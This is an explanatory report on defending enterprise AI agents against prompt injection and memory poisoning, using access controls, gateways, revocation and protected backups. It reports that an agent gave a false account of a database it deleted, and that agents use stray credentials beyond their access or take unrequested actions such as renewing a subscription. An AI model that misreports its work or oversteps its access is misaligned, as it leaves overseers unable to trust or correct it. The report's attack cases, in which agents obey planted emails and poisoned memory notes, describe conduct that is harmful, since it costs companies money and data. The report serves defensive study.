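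The study is limited evidence about this view as a whole, for two reasons. The 12 defences it tested relied on prompting, training, filtering or hidden test signals, so it did not test a design like CaMeL. It also noted that in older work on image recognition, training had produced real robustness when developers generated fresh attacks as training went on. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red follows that approach.

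By the end of 2025, attacks on the better models were succeeding much less often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if it caused a harmful action and, in most scenarios, left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents calling tools (4.82%), followed by agents operating a computer screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%).

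The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Even so, attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and successes against every model accumulated at a roughly steady pace for as long as people kept trying.

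### Results from 2026

Developers' system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing, report large improvements in resisting attacks during 2026, but also big differences between settings. According to VentureBeat, the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that read only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of using an agent that clicks through its web applications.

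In July, Anthropic wrote that in its tests of agents, Claude Opus 5 had improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

The zero result for Opus 5 is impressive but does not show that the problem is solved. The 129 scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they were, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The comparison with the previous model is also uncertain, because VentureBeat reported a browser figure of about 31% for Opus 4.8 before safeguards engaged, while the zero for Opus 5 describes Anthropic's own software, which may include those safeguards.

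Buyers will struggle to compare developers. VentureBeat found in May 2026 that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of use, while OpenAI published a single score for one kind and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. Independent competitions help, but their scores are hard to compare between rounds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds of Gray Swan's contest in late 2025 and in the first quarter, April, June, July and August of 2026. The organisers write new scenarios for each round and test newer models, so a lower score in August than in April could reflect easier scenarios.

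The most demanding recent test is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). Fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from Gray Swan's contest now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, and the team wanted to know whether the models had become robust or the attacks had become outdated. They built 100 scenarios and had 16 cooperating AI agents search for a working injection in each, with up to 320 queries to the target model. The targets performed as follows against the strongest attacker, which was built on Gemini 4 Argon.

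| Target model | Scenarios resisted within 150 queries | Scenarios resisted at full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Several features of the test make these figures worse than a company should expect in practice. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model. The injected goals were harmless, such as logging somebody's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor, so a model's refusal of harmful acts would not have blocked them. Few real attackers could query a company's agent hundreds of times and see each result. In a separate test, the researchers left Google's outside defences on and used a weaker attacker, which succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash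 within 25 queries.

The results also depended heavily on the attacker. Within 150 queries, attackers using any of three older Gemini models failed in every scenario against Gemini 4 Argon, but an attacker using Argon itself succeeded in 13% of them. A model's score in a system card may therefore become out of date as attackers get better models, even if the model itself doesn't change. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that companies should probably not rely on hardening the model alone. The open-weight models in the table (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) have little resistance to begin with.

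### How small failure rates add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attacker who sends the accounts-payable mailbox one malicious email each working day makes 100 attempts in about five months. If each email has a 0.5% chance of success, the attacker has a 39% chance of getting through at least once. Cutting the chance per email to 0.05% reduces the overall chance to about 5%.

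Independence is a strong assumption, but it can be checked against published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5's results on a Gray Swan test for one, ten and 100 attempts.

| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula works acceptably for ten attempts but poorly for 100, probably because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Attacks on the model succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail in others however many times the attacker tries, so later attempts are mostly made in the harder ones.

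The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker may learn from each failure. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in 87% of scenarios within 150 queries. If the attackers had kept succeeding at the same rate, it would have resisted about 74% at 320 queries, but it resisted only 66%. With 100 scenarios, some of that gap could be chance. A company can use the formula to see how a small success rate adds up over repeated attempts, but not to forecast how often attacks will succeed.

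### Whether a refusal can count as a control

NIST, the US standards institute, asked for comments on securing AI agents and received more than 80 substantive filings in March 2026. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary for the Technology Policy Institute, reports that filers broadly regard indirect prompt injection as the leading threat and defences inside the model as insufficient, and that filers reject "the model will refuse" as a control. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all want at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Elastic and CrowdStrike have an interest in that conclusion because they sell security products. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement carries more weight because its members, large AI developers, would gain from customers trusting their models.

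The objection is partly about evidence. If the accounting system bars the agent from editing bank details, an auditor can read the rule and predict how it will handle any attempt. A refusal rate covers only the attacks that somebody has tried. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about testing in general: failing to break a defence does not prove that it is robust. Mallah accepts models that supervise other models as a supplement but wants fixed controls applied first, arguing that a fixed control "cannot be deceived because it does not reason".

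That last claim goes too far. An attacker cannot argue a way past a fixed rule, but can get past it by supplying false facts. The telephone-number fraud got past the telephone check, which was a fixed rule, in this way. An agent that noticed a new telephone number and new bank details arriving in the same week might have stopped that fraud.

Defenders of trained resistance also reply that lower failure rates reduce losses. If 5% of attacks succeed and the average loss is $20,000, 100 attacks cost a company $100,000 on average. If only 0.5% succeed, they cost $10,000. These averages hold even if the attempts are not independent. Companies pay for spam filters for the same reason, though no filter catches everything.

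A low attack success rate also makes attackers work harder, since one who must send 300 emails to get one through gives the company 300 chances to notice. This protection is weaker if the attacker can test emails on the same model elsewhere and send only one that worked. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. A company's own harness and classifiers make such testing less reliable, but an attacker whose emails work half the time needs to send only a few.

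The reply is strong for losses that a company can absorb, such as a misdirected payment of a few thousand dollars, where the average is what matters. It is much weaker when one successful attack could destroy the customer database, because the company then cares about the chance of it happening even once. Better training lowers that chance too, and is worth having. But no published rate supports relying on it to limit the worst case, and when the other protections have failed, the model has usually been fooled already.

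Most of this objection does not apply to CaMeL, because its interpreter is fixed code that an auditor can read. However, the interpreter checks only the tool calls that pass through it. If the accounts-payable agent is allowed to run scripts, the interpreter can approve or refuse the call that starts a script, but it does not check the requests that the script then sends directly to the accounting database using the stray migration token.

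## The view that every reachable system must enforce its own limits

When a script presents the stray migration token, the accounting database is the last software that can reject it. If the token is valid, the database carries out the request. Some people would put the main protection at this point, by making the payment system, the code repository and the database each reject whatever the company has not authorised, regardless of what the agent intends.

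Proponents of this view argue that the agent's intention matters little to the loss. An agent that obeys a planted instruction, one that misreads a spreadsheet and a thief with a stolen token can all send the same request to delete the vendor records. A database that refuses the deletion stops all three, and the company does not have to work out which one sent the request. Training the agent has to address each cause separately, and it does not stop the thief.

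It is also easier to list what a company could lose than what might fool its agent. The accounts-payable agent can take three consequential actions as configured and 14 with the migration token, each a specific operation on a specific system, while nobody can list every email that would mislead it. Someone can write and test a rule for each operation. The rule still holds after the company changes models, and it applies equally to a careless employee or a contractor's forgotten script.

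### Who holds this view

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies treat AI security as part of ordinary cyber security. They argue that AI systems face many of the same threats as other IT because they run on software and hardware and communicate over networks, so companies should protect them with the same identity checks, layered defences and monitoring. The agencies do not claim that this is enough today. They warn that controls designed for people do not always work for agents, and that the relevant standards are immature.

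OpenAI wants access controls to stay effective even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned, and recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. Its enterprise guide accepts reviews by models as advice, but never as the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

The largest group of supporters responded to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published in January 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position in the filings was to extend existing security frameworks instead of building a separate one for agents. Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi were among the filers who took this position. Filers most often recommended three controls: least privilege, isolation and checks on the agent as it runs.

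NIST's summary of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, AI 800-5, May 2026), is more qualified. It reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back adoption, and that the fundamentals of cyber security remain relevant but need adapting. The filings show what the industry believes but don't measure how well the controls work.

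### One payment, from request to log

Suppose the clerk asks the accounts-payable agent to process a $4,200 invoice from Harrow Paper. The amounts and time limits are illustrative, but the sequence largely follows OpenAI's guide.

The agent first needs its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, listing it in a registry, and refusing any agent or key not on the list. Many companies do something simpler. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes people handing their own passwords to agents, and developers equipping agents with long-lived API keys, secret strings that a service accepts from anyone who has them. Both habits hide who acted. For example, if an agent logs in with a clerk's password, the accounting system records its actions as the clerk's.

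NIST points to existing standards that could replace these habits. SPIFFE provides identities for running software, and OAuth 2.0 lets a person delegate limited access without sharing a password.

An agent's identity establishes which agent is acting, but not what it is currently allowed to do. To set those permissions, the clerk's request creates a task, and a token records who made the request, which running agent will do the work, and the limits it must work within.

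```
TASK TOKEN
On behalf of   the clerk
Held by        accounts-payable agent, this run only
Purpose        match Harrow Paper's invoice, prepare its payment
May use        supplier mailbox, invoice folder, accounting system
Expires in     30 minutes
```

The harness presents the task token to a token service, which checks the request and exchanges the token for a credential with narrower permissions. The task token itself does not give access to the accounting system.

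```
ACCESS CREDENTIAL
Accepted by    accounting system only
Allows         prepare one payment to Harrow Paper, up to $4,200
Expires in     5 minutes
```

The second item is a task-scoped credential, which is short-lived and valid only for one task, resource and set of actions. The exchange lets the company refuse the agent before it reaches any system. OpenAI advises keeping credentials outside the model's context, so a planted instruction cannot make the model repeat them.

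If the contractor's migration token had worked this way, it would have expired long before the agent found it. NIST also recommends using a protocol called DPoP to tie tokens to a cryptographic key, so that someone who copies a token without the key cannot use it. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the original authorisation along when one agent hands work to another, and to narrow it at each handover.

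The agent's request next reaches a gateway, software between the agent and its tools that checks each call against the task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a central service to verify identity and permission for every request. That would have stopped the attacker who exploited the customer-support agent's stored start-up permissions. OpenAI adds that the gateway should refuse tools that aren't on an approved list. It should also hold back any new action introduced by a supplier's update to a tool, since the update may let a previously read-only connection write data.

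The accounting system then applies its own rules, even though the gateway has already approved the payment. This second check is useful because the gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it, while every payment has to pass through the accounting system. The accounting system also holds facts that the gateway may lack, such as the total prepared today and the date on which a supplier's bank account last changed. A daily cap of $25,000 in the payment system would reduce the most that the invoice agent could pay out in a day from $1 million (200 payments of $5,000) to $25,000. The cap would also cover every other agent and script that uses the same system.

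Network rules limit where the data can go. OpenAI considers permission to analyse customer records incomplete unless the agent's environment also restricts where it can send them. For the accounts-payable agent, the script runner might be allowed to connect only to the accounting system. The harness does not provide this isolation automatically. Companies often run agents in containers, which separate programs but share the core of one operating system. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told NIST that it prefers virtual machines because they do not share that core.

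Finally, the log should connect the clerk to the agent, the task, the action and the resulting change. It should also distinguish a payment the accounting system blocked from one it prepared, because only the second needs correcting. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, recommends trusting the receiving system's log over the agent's account. He works for a security vendor, but the advice is sound, given that the Replit agent reportedly gave a false account of the database it had deleted.

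### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

Suppose a security officer notices at 10:00 that the agent is preparing payments nobody requested, and stops the agent's process. A credential issued at 9:58 still works until 10:03, and another service that already holds it can keep using it until then. If the officer instead revokes the credential and leaves the agent running, the agent can no longer access the accounting system. However, a script that has already copied the vendor records can keep processing them, and a payment the bank has accepted will still go through.

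OpenAI therefore treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations, and wants responders to be able to do both. Suspending an agent should prevent the token service from issuing it new credentials, end its current tasks and sessions, and alert the systems it uses. Responders should then check that the work has stopped.

Revocation can fail without warning because some systems check only a token's signature and expiry date. They go on accepting a revoked token until it expires, without checking with the issuer whether it is still valid. The delay hardly matters for a credential that lasts five minutes, but if an API key never expires, the company has to find and change every system that accepts it.

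Credentials the agent has found are even harder to deal with. The company issued the migration token and the bank credential to other identities, so revoking everything it gave the accounts-payable agent leaves both working. To cut off the agent completely, responders need the map of its reach, including any credentials it could have found. A company can practise this before an incident, and OpenAI recommends drills that include a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

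### Where NIST's work stands

Companies can build much of this from existing standards, but NIST is still working out how those standards should apply to agents. Part of that work is developing control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a complete set of controls adapted for a particular use from a baseline such as SP 800-53, NIST's large general catalogue of security controls. The proposed AI overlays include ones for single-agent and multi-agent systems, but the annotated outline on the same page is for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify.

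Work on agent identity has moved further. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked basic questions, such as how a company might identify an agent and how agents differ from other software. The paper drew more than 600 responses. In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

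According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity that can be traced to whoever launched it and has minimal, temporary access. They separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST considers the tenets a set because preventing a confused-deputy attack takes several of them at once. It acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come.

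Incident response also needed attention. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm using its legitimate access. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, partly fills that gap. ("Super intelligence" is the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) Its definition covers significant actions that breach the operator's policies or controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. An agent that pays for a subscription on its own initiative could qualify, while one that obeys a malicious email would not.

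The ten practices are voluntary and are meant mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Parnes criticises the practices for leaving out identities and tokens, which would matter a good deal to a company whose systems an outside agent had entered.

NIST's choices could also affect who can sell these controls. Wallsten and Oh Lam see no dominant firm in the market now, but they warn that others will have to build to whichever identity design NIST adopts. Courts, insurers and government buyers may then treat a voluntary standard as the measure of reasonable care. ACT, an association of app developers, asked NIST not to assume that every company has the resources of a large cloud provider.

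### Permitted actions with an unauthorised result

OpenAI's subscription-renewal case is awkward for this view because none of the limits failed. The payment system had no rule to distinguish paying an existing bill from entering a new contract, and the two look much the same in that system.

A task-scoped grant helps only partly. The clerk's task token gives the purpose as matching an invoice and preparing its payment, and a renewal clearly falls outside that purpose. But a fixed rule cannot compare an action with a written purpose. A reviewing model could, but that would mean relying on a model's judgement again.

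The company can instead turn the purpose into facts that software can check. The credential in the example allows one payment to one supplier, so the agent could not use it to pay for the subscription. For agents with broader work, the accounting system could require every payment to cite an approved purchase order. The renewal has no purchase order, so the system would hold the payment until a person decides whether the company wants the contract. This works only if the agent cannot create or approve purchase orders. Docusign, which sells contract management software, made a similar point to NIST, using the example of a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint.

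Other harmful combinations involve two tools that a company might reasonably approve separately. OpenAI mentions access to sensitive data combined with the ability to send messages outside the company, and a command line combined with unrestricted internet access. It recommends dedicated security tests for combinations. Meta's Rule of Two restricts such combinations before the agent runs.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The accounts-payable agent's ten configured actions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. With the migration token, the agent has 26 actions, which form 325 pairs and 2,600 groups of three. A tester can narrow the work by starting with the consequential actions, since only 24 of the 45 pairs include one, and many of those will be obviously harmless. Removing the migration token reduces the testing far more than any careful selection of cases.

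Combinations of actions can also span several sessions, and a test confined to one session would miss them. In the telephone-number fraud, the two changes came days apart, probably under two separate, valid task tokens. But the accounting system stores the dates of both changes, so it could refuse new bank details for two weeks after any change to a supplier's contact information, unless the clerk confirmed them using contact details that predate the change. The rule would delay a few honest suppliers who had moved office and changed banks at about the same time.

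Someone has to think of each such rule, and no set of rules will cover every harmful action. CNAS, an American think tank, told NIST that organizations using agents must trust the agents' judgement as well as their execution. Limits on the surrounding systems reduce how much depends on that judgement, but it still determines what an agent does within those limits.

### When nobody knows in advance what the agent will need

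Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to conventional software, whose developers know which systems it will call. A company often uses an agent because it cannot specify the steps in advance. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* notes that an agent may need several data sources and tools, and that its behaviour may change as it gathers information. In the concept paper, NIST asks whether an agent's permissions should adapt in real time.

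Misjudging which permissions an agent needs causes problems either way. If they are too broad, the agent may use them in ways nobody expected. NIST warns that agents can try many routes to a goal, and may exploit vulnerabilities or pick up abandoned credentials even when their own access is narrow. If permissions are too tight, the agent keeps stopping, and OpenAI cautions that controls which obstruct legitimate work push staff towards tools with less oversight, such as personal accounts on services the company does not monitor.

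Supporters of system-side limits reply that a company need not predict everything if it can extend permissions safely. If Harrow Paper sends an invoice in euros and the agent has no source for exchange rates, the agent should pause and ask. The company can then grant read access to one exchange-rate service that expires after an hour. This causes a short delay, but giving the script runner standing internet access would have left a route for data to leak while the agent processed every other invoice. OpenAI prefers such time-limited grants to permanent extensions, and recommends reassessing the task after each one.

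If software approves a request based on the agent's explanation, an attacker who controls the agent can supply a convincing one. NIST expects people who must approve every request to start clicking "allow" without reading. Automatic approval is safest when it depends on facts that don't come from the agent, such as whether the supplier's contract specifies invoices in euros. Even then, it is much better suited to requests to read an exchange rate than to requests to change a bank account.

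The reply is therefore fairly convincing for routine work such as accounts payable, where unexpected needs are rare and usually small. It is weaker for an agent that investigates a system failure at night, because the agent may need unusual access quickly and nobody can predict which systems will be relevant. A company can still let such an agent read most data, excluding sensitive data, and require a new grant of permission before it changes anything.

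### Older systems with broad permissions

The fixes for accounts payable depend on the accounting system having separate permissions for a vendor's telephone number and bank account. Many systems don't offer this. An older product may have one permission to edit every field in vendor records, or a single API key that gives access to everything. NIST says such broad roles persist because of legacy technology, poor implementation and access that builds up over time because nobody removes it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that agents need finer-grained access than identity systems have implemented.

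Newer standards do not help if the old system cannot read them. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension can express a permission as specific as one payment to one supplier, but an accounting package from 2009 will not support it.

A company can put a gateway in front of such a system. The gateway holds the powerful key and offers the agent a short list of operations, such as "change a contact number" and "prepare a payment". When the agent chooses one, the gateway checks it and uses the key to make the request. The agent cannot change a bank account, because that operation is not on the list.

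This arrangement works only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway. The old system must accept connections only from the gateway and the staff who need access, and no copy of the key can be left in a shared folder. The gateway must also be able to interpret the requests it checks, which is simple for a change to one named field but difficult for a free-form database query or an agent that clicks through screens made for people. Because the old system's log will attribute every agent's changes to the gateway, the gateway must record which agent and task requested each change.

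A gateway can also become a confused deputy. Like Hardy's compiler, it has more authority than the programs that use it, and an error in its checks would give an agent access to the whole accounting system. If one gateway holds the keys to 30 old systems, an attacker who takes it over can reach all of them. Companies can limit the damage by running separate gateways for their most important systems and keeping each menu short enough for a person to review.

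Services that a supplier hosts on the public internet are harder to put behind a gateway, because the company does not control the network around them. The supplier may let the company restrict a key to the gateway's address, or issue keys with narrower permissions. If the supplier offers neither, anyone who has the key can bypass the gateway, so the company's protection depends on keeping it where the agent cannot find it.

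## The view that recovery must survive the agent's failure

Well-trained models, narrow credentials and gateways all make a harmful action less likely, but a company that runs agents for years should expect one to get through. People who put recovery first therefore want to keep the copies and records needed to rebuild the business where no agent can reach them, whatever credentials it obtains.

This approach requires little foresight. A company can use a clean copy of its vendor records to restore them whatever caused the damage, while a rule in the accounting system stops only the actions that somebody thought of. The approach also works for systems that cannot enforce their own limits. An accounting package from 2009 may have a single key that gives full access, but the company can still copy its database every night.

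Keeping one backup store that no everyday credential opens is also much easier than closing every path to the 11 systems that the accounts-payable agent can reach with the migration token. Nobody can be sure that there isn't another stray token somewhere. Staff can also rehearse a restoration from start to finish, but they cannot rehearse for every email that might fool the agent.

### Who makes the case

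Many of the people making this case sell backup products. *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026), from the data-platform company Snowflake, argues that an agent needs broad authority to be useful, so backups in the same account and under the same roles as the original data are not enough. Snowflake sells copies that no user, role, agent or account administrator can alter or delete. Veeam's *The Threat Surface Isn't Your Network. It's Agents Acting on Your Data* distinguishes a security failure, where nobody stops the agent, from a resilience failure, where nobody can restore a trusted state. It cites Veeam's own survey, in which 88% of enterprises were running or piloting agents and only 7% called themselves fully prepared to manage them.

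SC Media's *Controlling AI at machine speed* is marketing that looks like journalism. It was written by a custom-content strategist and presents a Veeam product as the way to reverse an agent's mistakes. Other vendors made a similar case about ransomware, malicious software that encrypts or destroys data to extort money. Cohesity's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework guide* recommends restoring from copies that predate the attack, and Rubrik's *Tackling NCSC guidance* cites British government advice to support features that Rubrik sells.

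The advice is independent of the vendors, and some of it is older than today's agents. Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues wrote in NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (2016) that some attacks cannot be stopped and that concentrating only on prevention is "a flawed approach". They also warned that recovery is usually far more complex than loading a backup. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (2024), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), pairs each measure with the threat it counters. NCSC wrote the measures for ransomware, but they apply to machine identities as well as people, so they also fit an AI agent with a powerful token.

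There is little research on recovering from agents' failures. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, counted 452 safeguards in the literature and classed two as recovery measures. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any way to roll back, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what it cost. The case for protected backups therefore rests much more on experience with ransomware and accidents than on tests with agents.

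### Putting copies out of reach

The accounts-payable company's migration token gives access to the backup store as well as the accounting database, so one script could delete both. The company needs another backup copy in a separate cloud account, with administrators who have no role in the first account.

If the accounting system sends the copies to the backup account, its credential should allow it only to add copies. If the backup account collects them, the accounting system doesn't need a credential for the backup account.

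The other main measures deal with different failures.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once copies | Someone with an administrator's access deletes or overwrites the backups | A copy made after the damage began preserves the damage |
| Separate account and administrators | One credential opens both the original and the copy | Someone leaves the backup login where an agent can find it |
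| Delayed deletion | Someone deletes copies by mistake or on purpose | Nobody notices until the delay has ended |
| Copy outside the provider | The provider fails, or deletes the data and its backups together | The outside copy is out of date |
| Protected logs | The agent erases or misreports what it did | The logs name the agent but not the task |
| Regular restore tests | A copy is incomplete or unreadable | The test shows that a file loads, not that its contents are right |

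Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a copy before a date set in advance. Delayed deletion is weaker, because it hides the copy at once and keeps it recoverable only for a set period. NCSC wants customer accounts to have no access to the area where deleted copies are held, since an attacker could otherwise empty it. It also warns that the delay helps only if somebody is watching for deletions. With a 14-day delay, if an agent deletes every copy on 20 December and nobody checks until 4 January, the copies are permanently lost.

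Sometimes a company has a good reason to delete a backup early. NCSC suggests that the backup service should refuse such requests from every customer account, including administrators and security scanners, until someone approves them through a separate channel agreed beforehand. A stolen token alone would then not be enough to delete a backup.

An attacker can also make a backup useless without deleting it. If the accounts-payable company keeps the encryption key for its backups in the secrets store, anyone with the migration token can make every copy unreadable. NCSC suggests keeping a master key on paper in a safe. An attacker could also disable every account that can open the backups, so NCSC recommends agreeing with the provider on another way to get access, such as a passphrase that staff keep on paper and give by telephone.

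Another method is to flood the store with bad copies. If the company keeps only its latest 168 copies and an agent can trigger a new one every minute, corrupted copies would replace all the clean ones in less than three hours. NCSC therefore recommends keeping copies for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number. It also recommends alerts when somebody tries to shorten that time, stop the backups or delete many copies at once, even if the attempt fails. The alerts should be sent through a channel that still works when the company's own systems fail.

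A copy with a second provider protects against failures that no setting at the first provider can prevent. Snowflake's locked copies, for instance, are part of its own platform, so a company that relies on them alone still depends on Snowflake. Rubrik points out that nobody can unplug cloud storage, so an "offline" copy in the cloud must be disconnected digitally when not in use.

Logs show which backup to restore. Without them, staff may know that the vendor records are wrong but not when the errors began. SC Media's *NIST develops guidelines for dealing with ransomware recovery* reports that NIST's advice on data integrity covers identifying the correct backup version, the altered data and who altered it, and that the advice applies to mistakes as well as attacks. The agent's own account is not a safe substitute for logs, as the Replit incident showed.

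Restore tests should check whether a backup's contents are correct as well as whether it loads. At the accounts-payable company, staff could load a backup into an isolated system, compare the total of unpaid invoices with the ledger's printed month-end report, and check a sample of bank accounts against signed contracts. They should also time the restoration to find out whether the company can meet its recovery time objective.

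### How long to keep copies

All these measures can work perfectly and still leave the company without a clean recovery point if the damage is slow and the copies expire too soon.

Suppose the company takes a snapshot every *S* hours and finds the damage *D* hours after it began. The last clean snapshot dates from some point in the *S* hours before the damage started. When staff find the damage, that snapshot is between *D* and *D* + *S* hours old. Two results follow:

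- The company is sure of having a clean copy only if it keeps copies for at least *D* + *S* hours.
- A full restore can discard up to *D* + *S* hours of work.

Suppose a company makes hourly copies and keeps them for seven days, or 168 hours. An agent starts corrupting vendor records, a few at a time, and a supplier's complaint exposes the problem ten days later. *S* is 1 and *D* is 240, so the company needed to keep copies for 241 hours. Its oldest copy dates from the fourth day of the damage, so all 168 copies contain corrupted records. Copying every minute would not have helped, because all 10,080 copies would also have contained corrupted records.

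Keeping some copies for longer solves the problem cheaply.

| Schedule | Longest delay it is sure to cover | Newest clean copy if staff find the damage after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly, kept for 7 days | 6 days 23 hours | None |
| Daily, kept for 30 days | 29 days | Up to 11 days old |
| Every 31 days, kept for 365 days | 334 days | Up to 41 days old |

Running all three schedules at once requires about 210 copies, while keeping every hourly copy for a year would require 8,760. The NCSC gives a similar example of keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year.

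For slow corruption, money spent on detection usually does more good than money spent on extra copies. *Offline backups in an online world* (James L, 2019), an NCSC blog post, gives the usual advice that more frequent copies mean less lost work, which is true when staff notice the damage quickly. If they take ten days to notice, a company with suitable retention would save at most 23 hours out of 11 days by copying hourly instead of daily. Finding the damage in five days would save five days of work. A weekly comparison of the bank accounts on file with signed supplier contracts would limit *D* to about a week for the most expensive kind of error.

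Agents make slow corruption more likely because their changes look routine. Commvault's *Four Tools, No Truth* describes a hypothetical attacker who alters the contract data that a procurement agent uses to check invoices. The agent reasons correctly from false figures, and its log shows only actions it had permission to take. Finance staff discover the problem only when they reconcile the accounts, after the agent has processed weeks of invoices.

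Restoring the whole system after ten days would also erase ten days of legitimate work. Staff could instead load the clean copy beside the live system and repair only the damaged records, but they would have to pick out the agent's bad changes from everyone else's.

### Restoring the agent as well as the data

A restored database may be corrupted again if the company restarts the same agent. Suppose a malicious email has left a note in the accounts-payable agent's memory that Harrow Paper has a new bank account and that somebody has verified it. The agent changes the vendor record. The company discovers the fraud, restores Monday's database and restarts the agent. The agent reads the note, sees that the vendor record doesn't match it, and changes the record again.

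*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard such notes are to remove. The researchers wrote 310 cases set in everyday work and ran each on 24 combinations of model, harness and memory system. In each case, an agent first read material containing a false or malicious instruction. If the instruction entered its memory, the researchers made two copies of that memory. They gave the agent an ordinary task with one copy, to see whether it acted on the instruction, and asked it to clean up the other.

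The instruction persisted in 84.2% of cases. Where it did, the agent went on to cause the planned harm 59.6% of the time. The clean-up removed the bad instruction and kept every required good memory in only 56.1% of those cases. The clean-up request did not identify the bad entry, so staff who already knew what to look for would probably do better. Repair rates with other memory systems differed by as much as 41.3 percentage points from the rate with the harness's built-in memory.

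Telling the agent about its mistake may not help either. In tests with three models from 2025, *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents relapsed after a correction if the bad entry stayed in memory. A company also cannot rely on the entry disappearing over time, because *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that summarising or shortening memory does not reliably remove malicious instructions.

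It is safer to restore memory from a protected copy made before the bad entry arrived, but the entry may arrive long before it causes visible harm. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent reads an instruction in a supplier's PDF on 30 May to use a temporary payment procedure until 30 June. It saves the procedure without the expiry date and, on 13 July, sends a payment to an obsolete account. Even if somebody notices the error that day, *D* for the agent's memory is 44 days. Daily copies kept for 30 days would all contain the false rule, although the same schedule would easily cover the payment records.

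Rolling memory back by 44 days also erases everything useful the agent learned in that time. Li, Guo and Yu (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose suppressing only the harmful memories, which they detect by weakly reactivating stored entries and looking for unusual patterns. They report that this cut the success of one type of memory poisoning by more than 95% while largely preserving ordinary performance. A company could use such a method to keep an agent useful, but relying on it without an older copy to restore would be risky.

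Memory is only one of the places where a bad instruction can survive. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also lists document stores, summaries, start-up instructions, plug-ins, tool descriptions and the model's own weights. Clearing the memory or replacing the model does not remove a bad instruction stored elsewhere, so the paper recommends identifying and resetting every place where the agent keeps state.

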